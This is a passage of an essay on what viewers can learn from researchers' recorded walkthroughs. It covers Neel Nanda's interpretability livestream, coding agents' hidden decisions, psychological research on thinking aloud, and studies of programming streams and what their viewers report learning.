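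Next, Nanda had to turn the question into an experiment, which required a task that the network could do only by recovering the order, a network large enough to do it, and a way to tell whether it had succeeded. This step belongs to the confirming mode, because he was testing something that should be true if a transformer can work out position. He evidently gave many of his reasons aloud, since Baker wrote that watching had taught him about experiment design and that Nanda explained the code he wrote himself. Viewers can infer the need for a second layer from the red, green and blue example, even without hearing him explain it.

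Then the network's loss kept jumping back up during training, when it should mostly have fallen, and Nanda spent 15 minutes trying to find out why. This doesn't quite fit any of his three modes, which concern what a trained network is doing, because the doubt here was about the program that trained it. Loss spikes can come from a bug, from steps that are too large, or from something interesting about how the network learns, and a researcher has to decide how much time to spend finding out which.

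A viewer called MadHatter found the likely cause in the code. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. Researchers often start with a low rate and raise it to its full value over the first steps. One way to do this is to multiply the full rate by the smaller of 1 and the step number divided by 100. The multiplier is then 0.5 at step 50, reaches 1 at step 100 and stays there. MadHatter noticed that Nanda had written "max" instead of "min", so the program used the larger number. The multiplier therefore stayed at 1 for the first hundred steps and then grew without limit, reaching 5 at step 500 and 20 at step 2,000. This explains why training was stable at first and became unstable later. MadHatter corrected the word, ran the notebook again and posted a much smoother loss curve.

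The mistake was still in the notebook when Nanda published it, so he probably hadn't found it in those 15 minutes. If so, he couldn't have told viewers the real cause, but anyone who read that line of code carefully could have worked it out. He still got a network that did the task, so carrying on without an answer did little harm. In a longer training run, the learning rate would have kept rising until training failed. Someone who watches only the video might learn that it is fine to move on from an unexplained spike. They would have to read the comments to learn to plot the learning rate first. Nanda gives the time he spent on the problem in his post but doesn't explain why he stopped there, and that explanation would help a beginner most.

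Once he had a working network, Nanda turned to what he calls his go-to toolkit, the plots and measurements he tries on most problems. He used it mainly to learn more about the network, although he already knew roughly what he was looking for. According to MadHatter, the plots at the end of the video show fairly clean positional embeddings coming out of the first layer's MLP. The counting explanation predicts them there, because attention first produces a signal such as 1/n, which the MLP can then convert into positional embeddings.

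These plots support the idea that the network counts, but they don't establish how. The MLP could also have used the variance that Chi and colleagues describe. One test would be to remove the first token's contribution to the first attention layer and see whether the positional embeddings disappear. If they remained, the network could not be relying on a distinctive first token. This would be research in the breaking mode, and neither Nanda's post nor the comments mention anyone trying it. *Tutorials*, the guide to the library later called TransformerLens, describes the notebook as making only "a start at analysing" the network.

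The final plots also showed tokens in the second layer attending to themselves, although the task requires attention to the previous token. The simple account doesn't predict this. MadHatter suggested that the network might be erasing the current token's information, which would otherwise interfere with the answer. Alternatively, the positional signal may have been too blurred for the head to distinguish the current position from the previous one. In that case, attention to the current token should get stronger later in the sequence, where neighbouring positions have more similar signals, whereas erasing would be equally useful at every position.

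Nanda told The Inside View that he thinks it is much better to start with several hypotheses than with none, and that two may be the ideal number. He expects both to be wrong, but uses them to suggest experiments and to notice surprises, because a researcher with no expectations can't tell which results are odd. The second-layer plot is a good exercise for viewers because it is surprising only to someone who has already worked out what the layer should do.

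The session ended there, and Nanda asked whether a second half was worth making. His post doesn't explain why he stopped. In the interview he said that when an experiment goes very well, he worries about wishful thinking and tries to prove himself wrong, but the first half of an investigation may end before he does that. A viewer who took the first half as a complete example could conclude that a clean plot is enough evidence.

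### What a coding assistant hides

One viewer, Baker, wanted Copilot's suggestions explained. Nanda said he would keep this in mind and wondered whether he should just turn Copilot off. When a researcher types a line, viewers can see the order in which they write its parts, where they hesitate and what they correct. A Copilot suggestion appears all at once, so viewers see the researcher accept it but can't tell whether they checked it carefully or only glanced at it. It's unclear from the comments whether Nanda typed the mistaken "max" himself or accepted it from Copilot, and viewers would draw a different lesson from each mistake.

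Coding agents hide much more, because they can write a whole program, run it and report the results from an instruction in ordinary English. Yad Konrad, who presents the March 2026 session from cybertronai, belongs to a group that wants to make AI training use less energy. The group uses a toy problem called sparse parity, in which a network has to work out whether the number of switched-on inputs is odd or even, counting only the few inputs that are relevant. In the session, Konrad has an agent called Claude Code summarise the group's messages and documents from the past week, run a baseline comparison across all its methods, launch several agents on separate experiments, and turn the findings into a task list.

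Much of the judgment in such a session can remain visible. The researcher has to choose a baseline, decide which experiments are independent enough to run at the same time, and pick out the findings that deserve more work. Viewers can read all of these decisions as instructions, and some may be clearer than they would be in hand-written code. Viewers no longer see the small decisions about how to prepare the data, set the learning rate or calculate an average, because the agent makes those unless someone tells it otherwise. A mistake like Nanda's could be in a file that neither the researcher nor the audience ever opens.

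A software developer's livestream shows more clearly how someone chooses between an agent's results. In *Building CreatorSignal*, Galarza (2026) had Claude Code make five versions of a feature that suggests video titles, and chose one that appears in a small pop-up window. Three more agents then reviewed another part of the program and found real bugs, including one that silently discarded some user input. Viewers could compare the five designs because the differences were visible on screen. Five analyses of the same experiment would be much harder to compare, since a plot based on a wrong calculation can look as good as a correct one.

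Agents also change which parts of research take up a person's time. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says he used to test a new idea by clumsily putting something together or asking a student to run a short experiment. Now he gives the question to Claude Code and gets a first answer with almost no human effort, though it may still take a few days of computing. A recording of him working this way would show little coding, leaving why he thought the question was worth asking and what he made of the answer.

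In interpretability, deciding whether to believe a result may now be harder than getting one. Tan (2025) argues in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that agents can already run interpretability experiments, and that during 2025 the bottleneck moved to reviewing their work and knowing when to trust it. Tan is developing a system that checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments replicate, and whether its findings generalise. A researcher could teach this kind of review, which Nanda's 2022 session barely covers, by making the same checks on camera, opening the code and saying what would make them reject the result.

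Whether viewers see any of this depends on what the researcher does while the agent is working. In *How I'm writing code in 2026*, the developer Zue says he used to watch the agent, try to follow what it was doing and interrupt when he wanted something different. Each interruption would show a viewer when an experienced person noticed a problem. But Zue now often works on several projects at once, and a recording of someone who has switched to another project shows only the agent's output.

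In *A new way to extract detailed transcripts from Claude Code*, Simon Willison describes a tool he built to extract the record of a session. A detailed transcript can preserve the person's instructions and the agent's replies, but not what the person was thinking between them. Publishing the transcript and code with the video would let viewers look for a mistake the researcher had missed, fix it and rerun the experiment, as MadHatter did with Nanda's notebook.

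## What thinking aloud reveals and leaves out

Even if Nanda gave viewers a reason for giving up on his loss spikes, they could not be sure it was the real one. Psychologists have argued about this for decades, because many of them record people thinking aloud to find out how people solve problems. They need to know whether what people say accurately reflects their thinking, and whether talking changes it.

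### What people can report

The most influential account of thinking aloud, *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980), argues that people can reliably report what they are paying attention to or have just stopped paying attention to. This information sits in short-term memory (now often called working memory), which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time. People who think aloud put some of those items into words.

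Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might hold the 45 and the 7, then the 3 they carry, then the first intermediate result, 315. They could say each of these aloud. Someone adding 3 and 4 remembers that the answer is 7, so they have no intermediate steps to report.

Practice makes more tasks resemble the second sum. Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practised skill to a compiled computer program, which runs faster because the computer no longer interprets each line. The skill typically becomes about ten times faster, but its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory, so the person can't report them. Recognising something familiar can take as little as a twentieth of a second, and people are aware only of the result. This is a problem for research walkthroughs because the experts viewers most want to hear have had the most practice. A second-year student might explain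 how to read a loss curve more fully than someone who has read thousands of them.

Mental images pose a different difficulty because people have to translate them into words. This takes some time and attention, and if the task needs that attention, people may never describe what they imagine. Viewers may therefore hear the least during the hardest parts of the work, which fits Matuschak's habit of going quiet when he got stuck.

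### Voicing a thought and explaining it

Ericsson and Simon also distinguish between voicing thoughts and explaining them. Voicing a thought, even a mental image that must first be put into words, should slow people down a little without changing what they do. Explaining can change what they do, because they have to look for reasons and so attend to things they would otherwise have ignored. Selecting what to report has a similar effect. For example, drivers who have agreed to call out every hazard must keep checking whether what they see counts as one.

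Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this prediction in 2011 by combining 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while working with people who worked silently. Plain thinking aloud made almost no difference to performance, with a correlation of −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But people who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent groups. Both kinds of talking tended to make the work take longer. Ericsson was testing his own theory, though mostly with other people's data.

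Someone making a walkthrough is usually explaining. Ericsson and Simon point out that even describing something to another person takes extra work, because the speaker has to find words the listener will understand. A narrator may therefore work differently from usual, and quite possibly better. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) mentions two earlier experiments that suggest why. In one, people choosing between gambles did better when they talked, perhaps because talking motivated them to do the multiplication involved. In the other, people who expected to answer publicly for their predictions about someone's personality reasoned in more complex ways and were more accurate.

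If an audience has this effect on researchers, viewers see a more careful version of the expert's method. That may well be the version to copy, but it is a poor guide to how many checks the expert normally skips. It also complicates Nanda's advice to watch his recordings to learn how fast to move, since he probably works faster when he isn't talking.

### Reasons people make up

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't observe what caused their own behaviour, and offer a plausible cause instead. In their best-known experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said no.

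Ericsson and Simon accept that people in such experiments identified the real causes no better than onlookers did, but they attribute this to the questions. The experimenters asked participants to explain their motives afterwards, and answering required information the participants had never attended to, so they could only guess. Asking people how they generally do a task has the same weakness, because they may describe how they think it should be done.

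How much to trust someone's report of a thought depends on whether and how they were asked about it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone solved a problem by first aiming for an intermediate goal. The researcher could ask about that specific goal, ask whether there were any such goals, or listen for the person to mention one. Ericsson and Simon put the most trust in an unprompted mention, since anyone can say yes to a question without remembering anything.

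The same reasoning applies to a walkthrough. If a researcher says "I'm expecting this head to look one token back" before the plot appears, that is good evidence of what they were thinking. An explanation ten minutes later of why they made the plot is much weaker evidence. It may still be good advice, because a made-up reason can be sound. But a viewer who follows it may be learning the expert's theory of research, which could differ from how the expert does research.

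People sometimes don't know where an idea came from. Schooler and colleagues describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who gave people a hint for a puzzle and made it look accidental. People who remembered building the solution step by step also remembered the hint, but those who said the answer came suddenly showed no sign of having noticed it. A researcher who suddenly has an idea during a livestream might likewise not realize that a plot from half an hour earlier prompted it.

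### Whether talking gets in the way of new ideas

Even with an average effect near zero, thinking aloud could harm performance on some tasks. Schooler and colleagues looked for such harm in insight problems, where people usually get stuck and then suddenly see the answer after dropping an assumption. One example is turning a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving only three.

In their first two experiments, students stopped after two minutes on each problem and spent 90 seconds either writing down how they had been trying to solve it or doing a crossword. In the first experiment, the writers solved 36 per cent of the problems and the crossword group solved 46 per cent. In the second, the writers solved 37 per cent, the crossword group 48 per cent, and a third group, who worked without a break, 51 per cent. The crossword group's advantage over the writers therefore did not come from having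 a rest.

Writing about one's strategy is a kind of explaining, so these results don't contradict Ericsson and Simon. The third experiment was a harder test for their theory because students simply thought aloud while they worked. Those who talked solved far fewer insight problems than those who kept quiet, but did about as well on ordinary problems that can be solved step by step. A fourth experiment had the same pattern, with a gap of 35 percentage points on insight problems and less than 2 on ordinary ones. Schooler and colleagues think that solving an insight problem depends on memory searches people can't put into words, and that talking draws attention away from those searches.

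In the fourth experiment, some students received a hint that they might be stuck in the wrong approach and should consider another. The hint didn't help, and among the students who got it, those who talked did worse on the ordinary problems too, by 29 points. Schooler and colleagues suggest that these students had begun searching their memories for something they had missed, as they would on an insight problem. Researchers are nearly always in this position, since nobody tells them in advance whether the obvious approach will work. The effect, if it is real, could therefore extend to much more of their work than the occasional flash of insight.

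Ericsson and Simon objected that the instructions in the third and fourth experiments told students to voice "anything you read", which may have led them to reread the problem and fix the wrong interpretation in their minds. Ericsson (2002) also discussed these effects within his and Simon's theory, whose procedures encourage people to express their thoughts freely. Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg gave people more practice at thinking aloud. They compared 34 people who talked with 18 who stayed silent on a classic insight problem about a candle, and found no harm from thinking aloud.

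In *Verbalization and problem solving*, Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty ran a larger test in which 80 students attempted 32 problems, with half the students working silently and half thinking aloud. They suspected that Schooler's insight problems had been hard to talk through because they involved shapes, so they included both spatial and verbal problems in the insight and non-insight sets. Thinking aloud did not harm performance significantly more on insight problems than on non-insight ones. It did seem to hurt on spatial problems, where the students thinking aloud did worse on 14 of 16, compared with 3 of 16 verbal problems. Students had only four minutes per problem, so some of this could be the slowing that Ericsson and Simon expected.

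Kiyokawa and Dienes (2019), in *Getting Insight by Talking to Others*, argue that this result is a weaker refutation than it looks. In Schooler's third experiment, talking lowered performance by about 25 points on insight problems and 5 on the others, a difference of 20. Scaled down from six minutes per problem to four, the difference becomes about 13 points. Gilhooly and colleagues found a difference of 4 points, with a margin of error so wide that the data barely favour either hypothesis. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another, was 0.92, where 1 would favour neither. Their later reanalysis, Kiyokawa and Dienes's *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, concluded that some other studies had also been wrong to report no effect.

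Their 2019 experiment tested whether it matters who the words are for, which is close to the question about walkthroughs. People worked on a puzzle in which four pieces form a T, then paused to write a private record of their attempts, advice for other people, or something about their hobbies. Eight of the 11 who wrote about hobbies solved the puzzle, compared with 3 of 11 who wrote for themselves and 5 of 12 who wrote for others. With so few people, the difference between the last two groups is very weak evidence that the audience matters.

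The most dramatic result comes from *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025), in which 120 students attempted one problem each. Half had to make a deer drawn with five lines face another direction by moving one line. Of the students who worked silently, 57 per cent solved the problem, compared with 13 per cent of those who talked. The other half had an arithmetic puzzle with letters in place of digits, and talking raised the success rate from 30 to 80 per cent. But the talkers also had to explain their procedure, which goes beyond thinking aloud, and one problem of each type is weak evidence for a general rule.

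For each experiment, the table shows how many percentage points better the comparison group did on insight problems than the people who put their thoughts into words.

| Experiment | How people put their thoughts into words | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Schooler and colleagues, first and second | Wrote about their approach during a break | 10 in each |
| Schooler and colleagues, third | Thought aloud | 25 |
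| Schooler and colleagues, fourth, without the hint | Thought aloud | 35 |
| Gilhooly and colleagues | Thought aloud | 4 |
| Kiyokawa and Dienes | Wrote about their approach during a break | 38 |
| Macchi and colleagues | Thought aloud and explained | 44 |

These gaps vary too much to support a single figure. The experiment with the most problems found the smallest gap, which suggests that some of the large gaps depend on the particular puzzles. Still, explaining seems to help people with work they can do in steps, and it may hurt when they have to picture something or abandon an assumption. Speaking aloud probably doesn't cause the harm by itself. Macchi and colleagues cite an experiment by Linden Ball and colleagues in which people who repeated a familiar string of numbers aloud did better on insight problems than people who worked silently.

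A researcher making a walkthrough is also free to stop talking, which most of these students were not. In several of the experiments, anyone who fell silent for 15 seconds was reminded to keep talking. But in 1937 the psychologist Durkin noticed that people usually went quiet just before a sudden solution. A researcher who fills every pause for the audience may therefore lose some ideas, and editing out the pauses hides when the ideas came.

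### What surgeons leave out

Even if talking did no harm, it could still leave out much of an expert's thinking. The best measurements of how much it leaves out come from surgery, where researchers use a method called cognitive task analysis. An interviewer takes an expert through a procedure and asks about each step and choice. The researchers turn the answers into a checklist and compare it with what experts say when they teach.

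In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons, all known in their department as outstanding teachers, performing a colonoscopy in front of trainees. They asked the surgeons to "think out loud" and describe steps and decisions as thoroughly as possible. The surgeons mentioned 46 to 61 per cent of the essential steps, but explained how to do only 26 to 50 per cent of them. Of 16 decision points, such as how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm, they described 43, 25 and 38 per cent.

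After the procedure, the researchers asked each surgeon to recall anything they had left out, and the surgeons still did not give a complete account, so they weren't holding back to spare the trainees. The checklist has weaknesses, though. A single analyst compiled it from interviews with the same three surgeons, and some of the decisions may not have come up with an easy patient.

A later study of the same kind, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), fixed one of these problems by drawing up the checklist with help from three additional surgeons. Three experts teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the neck, left out an average of 51 per cent of the action steps and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to do an action only 13 per cent of the time. The checklist had only five decisions, so the 73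 per cent is rough. But in both studies the experts left out most of their decisions, which are what someone watching to learn judgment would want to hear.

Without prompting, the experts described 44 per cent of all the steps. When an interviewer questioned them, they described 66 per cent, which still left out about a third.

### Psychologists describing their own research

Surgeons repeat the same operation many times, so they may do more steps automatically than researchers, who are supposed to be doing something new. The closest evidence on research comes from David Feldon, who studied how people design psychology experiments and interpret the results.

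Feldon (2007), in *Experimental design and analysis strategies*, found that experts and less experienced researchers used the same three strategies. Some began with a strong prediction from a theory and interpreted the results in light of it. Others started with a complicated exploratory design, hoping a pattern would suggest a hypothesis. The rest ran the simplest experiments they could and built up an interpretation one result at a time. Feldon could identify the strategies, but participants left out at least 48 per cent of the steps they took to design their studies and evaluate the results.

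This should make viewers cautious about the three ways of working that Nanda described in his interview, because a researcher can name a strategy correctly and still leave out much of what carrying it out involves. He may be right about all three, and the first two of Feldon's strategies look similar to his confirming and exploring.

People's accounts of their own thinking can be inaccurate as well as incomplete. Feldon (2010), in *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, followed people at different levels of expertise as they designed simulated experiments and analysed the data, and found that their explanations of their own problem solving were largely inaccurate. People who did more abstract thinking, such as building a mental model or assessing a situation, also made more inaccurate statements. This is a problem for walkthroughs because assessing a situation is much of what a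 researcher does before deciding what to try next.

Feldon studied people's explanations, which Ericsson and Simon would expect to be less reliable than thoughts voiced as they occur. A narrator who mostly says things like "now I'm checking whether the labels are right" could therefore be more reliable than Feldon's participants. But most walkthroughs mix such narration with explanations, and the explanations are often what viewers remember and quote.

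Feldon (2007) reviewed research on experts' accounts of their own methods and concluded that teaching materials based on what experts freely recall contain mistakes and gaps that hinder students. Materials based on structured interviews worked better.

### Which decisions viewers can hear

Narration should work best for decisions that a researcher makes slowly and in words. A researcher who is deciding between two experiments, or working out what a plot would look like if a guess were wrong, has the relevant thoughts in mind and can voice them with little distortion. The same is true of a researcher who drops an approach because of a rule, such as Nanda's advice to try another approach after two hours without learning anything.

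Thinking aloud reveals much less about decisions that start with noticing something. When a researcher glances at a curve and says "that's weird", viewers learn that it is weird but not what gave it away. They also don't hear about options that never occurred to the expert, perhaps because experience had ruled them out years before. A researcher may also drop an idea after losing confidence in it without knowing why, and then give a sensible reason because the audience expects one.

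Viewers can still learn from what the researcher does. If an expert looks twice at one plot out of thirty, the choice is informative even without an explanation, and a group that pauses to predict the next step, as Riggs's did, may notice it. Studies of programming streams and of mathematicians thinking aloud give some idea of how often viewers could find this kind of unspoken knowledge.

A colleague on the call could also help the narrator by asking a few of the questions used in cognitive task analysis, or the researcher could watch the recording that evening and stop at each choice, much as Schoenfeld went back over his solutions with his students. A full analysis would take far too long for most recordings, since Sullivan and colleagues report that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture an hour of expertise. The most useful question is probably "What did you just notice?",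 asked within a few seconds. "Why did you do that?" is more likely to get the kind of answer the shoppers gave about the stockings.

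## What expert streams contain and what viewers say they learn

Someone streaming a programming project can plan less of what to say than a surgeon teaching a colonoscopy, who knows roughly what will happen. Bugs, missing data and viewers' questions keep interrupting the stream. In *Streamers Teaching Programming, Art, and Gaming*, Drosos and Guo (2021) studied what streamers teach when this happens. They analysed 20 archived streams by 20 different creators, five each in web development, data science, digital art and gaming. The streams lasted from about ten minutes to more than two and a half hours. Two researchers watched each one as an apprentice would, noting anything useful that the streamer taught without having planned to.

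### Lessons nobody planned

Drosos and Guo found four kinds of unplanned lesson. The most obvious comes from errors, which force streamers to solve problems they haven't prepared for. One web developer ran into trouble while putting a personal site online, noticed that a server configuration file was also broken, and decided to fix it. The developer apologised at the end for "such a mess", but the most popular comment under the video was "Watching you hilariously deal with typical everyday issues is the best part."

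Streamers also improvised examples. A data scientist analysing the Women's World Cup couldn't find some figures he needed, so he wrote a program to collect them from web pages. He then discovered that they were already in another of his tables, but he kept the program as an example of web scraping. Viewers could learn from it how to write a scraper. They may have had to work out for themselves the lesson about judgment, which was to look through the other tables first.

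The third kind is the tangent. The same data scientist noticed a score of 13–0, thought it unusual, and searched the news to check it. Drosos and Guo class this as a digression, though they also call it a good expert habit. It may have been the best moment in the stream for learning research judgment, because viewers saw which number he doubted and how much effort he spent checking it.

Finally, streamers paused to give general advice about what they were doing. After spending some time investigating missing data, another data scientist explained why such tedious work should come early. Someone who skipped it might not realise that 20 million people were missing from the analysis until they were about to publish the paper. Unlike readers of the same advice in a textbook, these viewers had just watched an expert follow it.

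Drosos and Guo do not report how often each kind of lesson occurred, and they chose streams whose makers meant to teach. They were also looking for lessons, and an ordinary viewer might have missed the ones they found.

### What the streamers left unsaid

The researchers also noticed places where a streamer could have explained something but didn't. They suggest three reasons, taken from earlier work on tacit knowledge.

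One reason is that experts recognise patterns they can't reduce to rules. After looking at his raw tables, the World Cup analyst quickly made several plots to get a feel for the data. He could have plotted it in many other ways, and he didn't say why he chose these. This is a serious gap for viewers hoping to learn from research walkthroughs, since choosing what to plot is a large part of exploratory research.

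He may have been able to explain his choice but didn't because he thought the reasons were obvious or was in a hurry. Drosos and Guo did not interview the streamers, so they could only infer their thinking from the video. Surgeons described more of their steps once an interviewer questioned them, so a viewer who had asked "why that plot?" in the chat might have got at least part of an answer.

Knowledge can also stay unspoken because it depends on the situation. One gamer admitted he could hardly teach a particular boss fight except by telling people to wing it. Here, a recording is better than written advice because it shows the situation the expert was responding to. But each recording shows only one situation, so viewers would need to watch many fights, or many confusing plots, to learn what the expert's responses have in common.

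The last reason is that practised actions become so automatic that experts no longer notice them. One artist's advice to viewers who wanted to draw better eyes was to draw a hundred of them, and a gamer told viewers to use a movement "PROPERLY" without saying what that meant. Drosos and Guo saw this most often in art and gaming, where much of the skill is manual. Programmers have routines too, but they sometimes notice when they have skipped an explanation. One web developer deleted a block of code with a keyboard shortcut, realised that viewers might not know it, and went back to explain.

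### Silence while debugging

Programmers also go quiet at the moments when viewers would most like to hear them. Alaboudi and LaToza (2019), in *An Exploratory Study of Live-Streamed Programming*, watched 20 hours of archived video from ten sessions by seven streamers. They then sent all seven a two-question survey, and five replied. The streamers often fell silent while working out what might have caused a bug. One wrote that when he was concentrating on code, he could forget about the camera and stop explaining his thinking clearly. Another thought narration was the hardest part of streaming, because people aren't used to voicing their thoughts while they program.

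In one session, a streamer had already tested several wrong ideas about a bug. He read the error message and said he thought he knew the cause, but wanted to confirm it before saying what it was. A viewer asked whether he had forgotten to copy a particular folder. He doubted it but tested it anyway, and the viewer was right. The streamer had withheld his own guess out of caution, but viewers who wanted to learn how he debugs needed to hear it before he tested it. Experts who announce only the guesses they have confirmed will seem right much more often than they are.

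Another streamer, who maintains a popular open-source project, went through 69 bug reports and proposed changes in just over two and a half hours. He stopped work on some of the bugs before fixing them and moved on to others. He must have made many decisions about what deserved his time and when to give up, the kind that research walkthroughs are supposed to teach. But the session had no clear goal, and some viewers asked when it would end. Alaboudi and LaToza don't say whether he explained why he dropped those bugs.

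Some viewers also contributed. The researchers counted 38 occasions on which streamers and viewers exchanged tips, and seven on which viewers reported a bug or helped to fix one. Most viewers stayed silent, though. In one session, more than 50 people watched but only 12 wrote in the chat. Typical streams may be even quieter, because the researchers chose only sessions in which viewers interacted with the streamer.

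### How often professionals run their code

Counting what experts do in recordings can also reveal things that nobody says aloud. Alaboudi and LaToza (2021), in *Edit-Run Behavior in Programming and Debugging*, measured how often programmers stop editing to run their code. The study used 28 hours of streamed work by 11 professionals, each with at least seven years' experience contributing to open-source projects, which included the web browser Firefox. The researchers divided the videos into episodes of debugging and episodes of other development work, then split each episode into cycles of editing and running.

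| | Debugging | Other development |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 89 | 104 |
| Total time | 15.3 hours | 13.1 hours |
| Average length of an episode | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Average cycles per episode | 7 | 2 |
| Average length of a cycle | 1 minute | 3 minutes |

These experienced programmers spent more than half their time debugging. This could reassure a beginner who spends all afternoon fixing bugs and suspects that they are bad at programming. Beginners can also compare their pace with that of the professionals, who, while debugging, typically made a small change, usually to one file, and ran the program again about a minute later. This resembles Nanda's advice to make a new plot at least every few minutes.

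Cycles took five minutes on average instead of one when the programmers had to do something else partway through, such as search for related code or read documentation. The professional working on Firefox spent almost a fifth of his cycle time searching and moving between files, because he wanted to be sure he understood how the browser stored some data before he changed it. He therefore needed to recognise when he didn't understand the code well enough to experiment with it, as well as to work quickly.

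The figures are less useful for judging when to give up, because a debugging episode ended when the programmer either fixed the bug or stopped trying, and the average of seven cycles combines both outcomes. A quarter of the episodes lasted longer than about 12 minutes, so Nanda's 15 minutes on his loss spikes would have been among the longer ones. The comparison is loose because he also had to wait for a network to train. The professionals may also have worked at an unusual pace because they had an audience. In the earlier study, two streamers said they usually finish the same work faster when they aren't streaming.

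### Programming with AI on camera

Programmers who let AI write their code now have to judge large amounts of code they didn't write. Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, studied how they do it. Vibe coding means building software mostly by telling a language model what you want. The researchers searched YouTube and Twitch in the spring of 2025 and found 35 videos. They wanted recordings that showed most of a serious project with few cuts, and in which the programmer thought aloud. Only six clearly met these conditions, and one of those then disappeared from Twitch, leaving about eight and a half hours of video to analyse.

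The programmers rarely read the AI's code line by line. They glanced at the size and shape of the changes, looked for a few familiar names, and then usually tried out the program. One accepted a large number of changes within two seconds because he could tell they were what he wanted, but viewers would have seen little more than a click. They learned more from another programmer, who watched the AI build a diagram out of basic web code and said that it felt like "reinventing the wheel", since some library could probably do the job. Because he said this as he thought of it, viewers could connect it to the code on the screen.

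Sarkar and Drosos warn that all these programmers were performing for an audience. One said that he could test part of his program but would "just wing it", apparently to keep the video moving. Another sometimes chose where to stop based on the length of the video. Someone learning from these recordings when to test and when to stop might pick up habits that suit a video but lead to bad software.

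### What viewers say they get from streams

Yan Chen, Walter Lasecki and Tao Dong interviewed 14 streamers and 12 viewers for *Towards Supporting Programming Education at Scale via Live Streaming*. The viewers liked to hear how streamers think and to see them make mistakes. They could be disappointed when a streamer was only "copying and pasting" code written in advance. One viewer complained that heavily edited videos are unrealistic because the program flows from start to finish and the programmer never has to look anything up. He also said that unedited streams were more entertaining and easier to sit through, so it's hard to know how much of his preference had to do with learning.

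Many of these viewers had no particular problem to solve when they watched. The same man looked up specific errors on a question-and-answer site, and watched streams to see how someone structures a whole project. Most viewers were satisfied with the streams they had watched in full, but only a few had directly applied a technique from one in their daily work. They may have learned more than they realised, since better judgment might not feel like a technique, or they may have enjoyed the streams and learned little.

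Following a stream took effort. One viewer fell behind whenever he missed a line or stopped to look something up, and another searched the web for unfamiliar terms while he listened. Recordings solve part of this problem because viewers can pause them. Six of the 12 had gone back to the archive of a stream they had seen live. When Chen and colleagues asked what viewers wanted from archived streams that they couldn't get from edited videos, four mentioned the streamer's thought process, while others wanted the questions and answers or news of recent techniques. Seven said they often struggled to find the part they wanted.

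Viewers also have to decide whom to trust. One viewer knew that a streamer had a PhD in computer science and took this as a sign that the streamer's knowledge was "legitimate". Like Polanyi's apprentice, he had to trust an expert he couldn't yet judge, and the degree was the best evidence he had.

Kokinda and Boyer (2025), in *The Other Side of the Screen*, surveyed people who watch software and game development streams, and interviewed nine of them. They report 39 survey responses in their abstract and conclusion, but in describing their method they say they received 55 and kept 37. They conclude that learning draws viewers in and community keeps them watching. Several participants described this change in their own habits, but the researchers questioned people at only one point in time, so the conclusion depends on viewers correctly remembering why they started. When participants ranked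 their reasons for watching, interacting with the streamer and the community came first, with enjoyment a close second.

Viewers who ranked learning lower had not necessarily learned less. One said that a good community motivated them to pay attention and learn, and another ranked entertainment first but still found ideas for a project. An interviewee compared one stream to mentorship because "you can hear his thought processes and why he's making decisions". Others used streams mainly as company. One kept a stream on a second monitor to feel less alone while working, and another found it easier to stay on task when someone else was working too. Company may be a good reason to watch, but viewers busy with their own work will miss much of the streamer's reasoning.

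About 58 per cent of participants said they had used something from a stream directly in their work, a third said they had not, and the rest were unsure. These percentages correspond to 23, 13 and 3 people, which suggests that 39 is the right total for this question. The result looks much better for streams than Chen and colleagues' result, but a viewer could truthfully answer yes after picking up a single keyboard shortcut in several years of watching. Ericsson and Simon's warning about direct questions also applies, since people can easily say yes without remembering a particular occasion. Participants had also been programming for more than eight years on average, and nearly half worked as software or game developers, so many were not newcomers.

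### The comments on Nanda's recording

For alignment research, the evidence from viewers is mostly comments. Six people besides Nanda commented under his first real-time recording, and two of them, Logan Riggs and Garrett Baker, described what watching it was like.

Riggs reported that his group of five had a lot of fun predicting what would come next and couldn't think of any feedback. Pausing to predict gave them something to compare with Nanda's decisions, which someone playing a stream on a second monitor doesn't have. But Riggs didn't say how often the group was right or whether their predictions improved during the session. Writing down each prediction would have given them a rough measure of whether they were learning to think like Nanda.

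Baker's comment is the better evidence because he named a mistake of his own, experimenting without a theory. He sometimes got interesting pictures, but he "had no clue what to do with" them and couldn't think of follow-up questions. He thought this was because he had no explicit guess about the network that the results could support or contradict. This is a fairly specific lesson about research judgment. Baker could have read the same advice in a textbook, but he might not have noticed that it applied to him until he saw someone work differently.

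His comment still describes only a realisation. He doesn't mention designing any later experiment differently, and people often recognise a bad habit without losing it. MadHatter is the only commenter who showed a skill, by finding and correcting the likely cause of the loss spikes, but he presumably knew how learning rates work before he watched. Another commenter, who was new to the field, asked for more of these videos. The request is evidence of demand, but someone who merely found the videos interesting could have made it too.

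### Enjoying a stream and learning from it

Viewers who get nothing from streams tend to stop watching, and these studies would have missed them. Chen and colleagues interviewed only people who took part in programming streams at least once a month. Kokinda and Boyer recruited many of their participants through the streamers, and acknowledge that this may have brought in loyal fans who felt some pressure to be positive. Even if every participant had reported learning a great deal, that would not show what would happen if a research programme made all its newcomers watch ten hours of walkthroughs.

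Viewers may also be wrong about how much they have learned. An expert's decision can seem obvious once the expert has made it, and viewers may then believe they would have made it too. None of these researchers gave viewers a problem to solve on their own afterwards, or compared viewers' later work with that of similar people who had spent the time practising instead.

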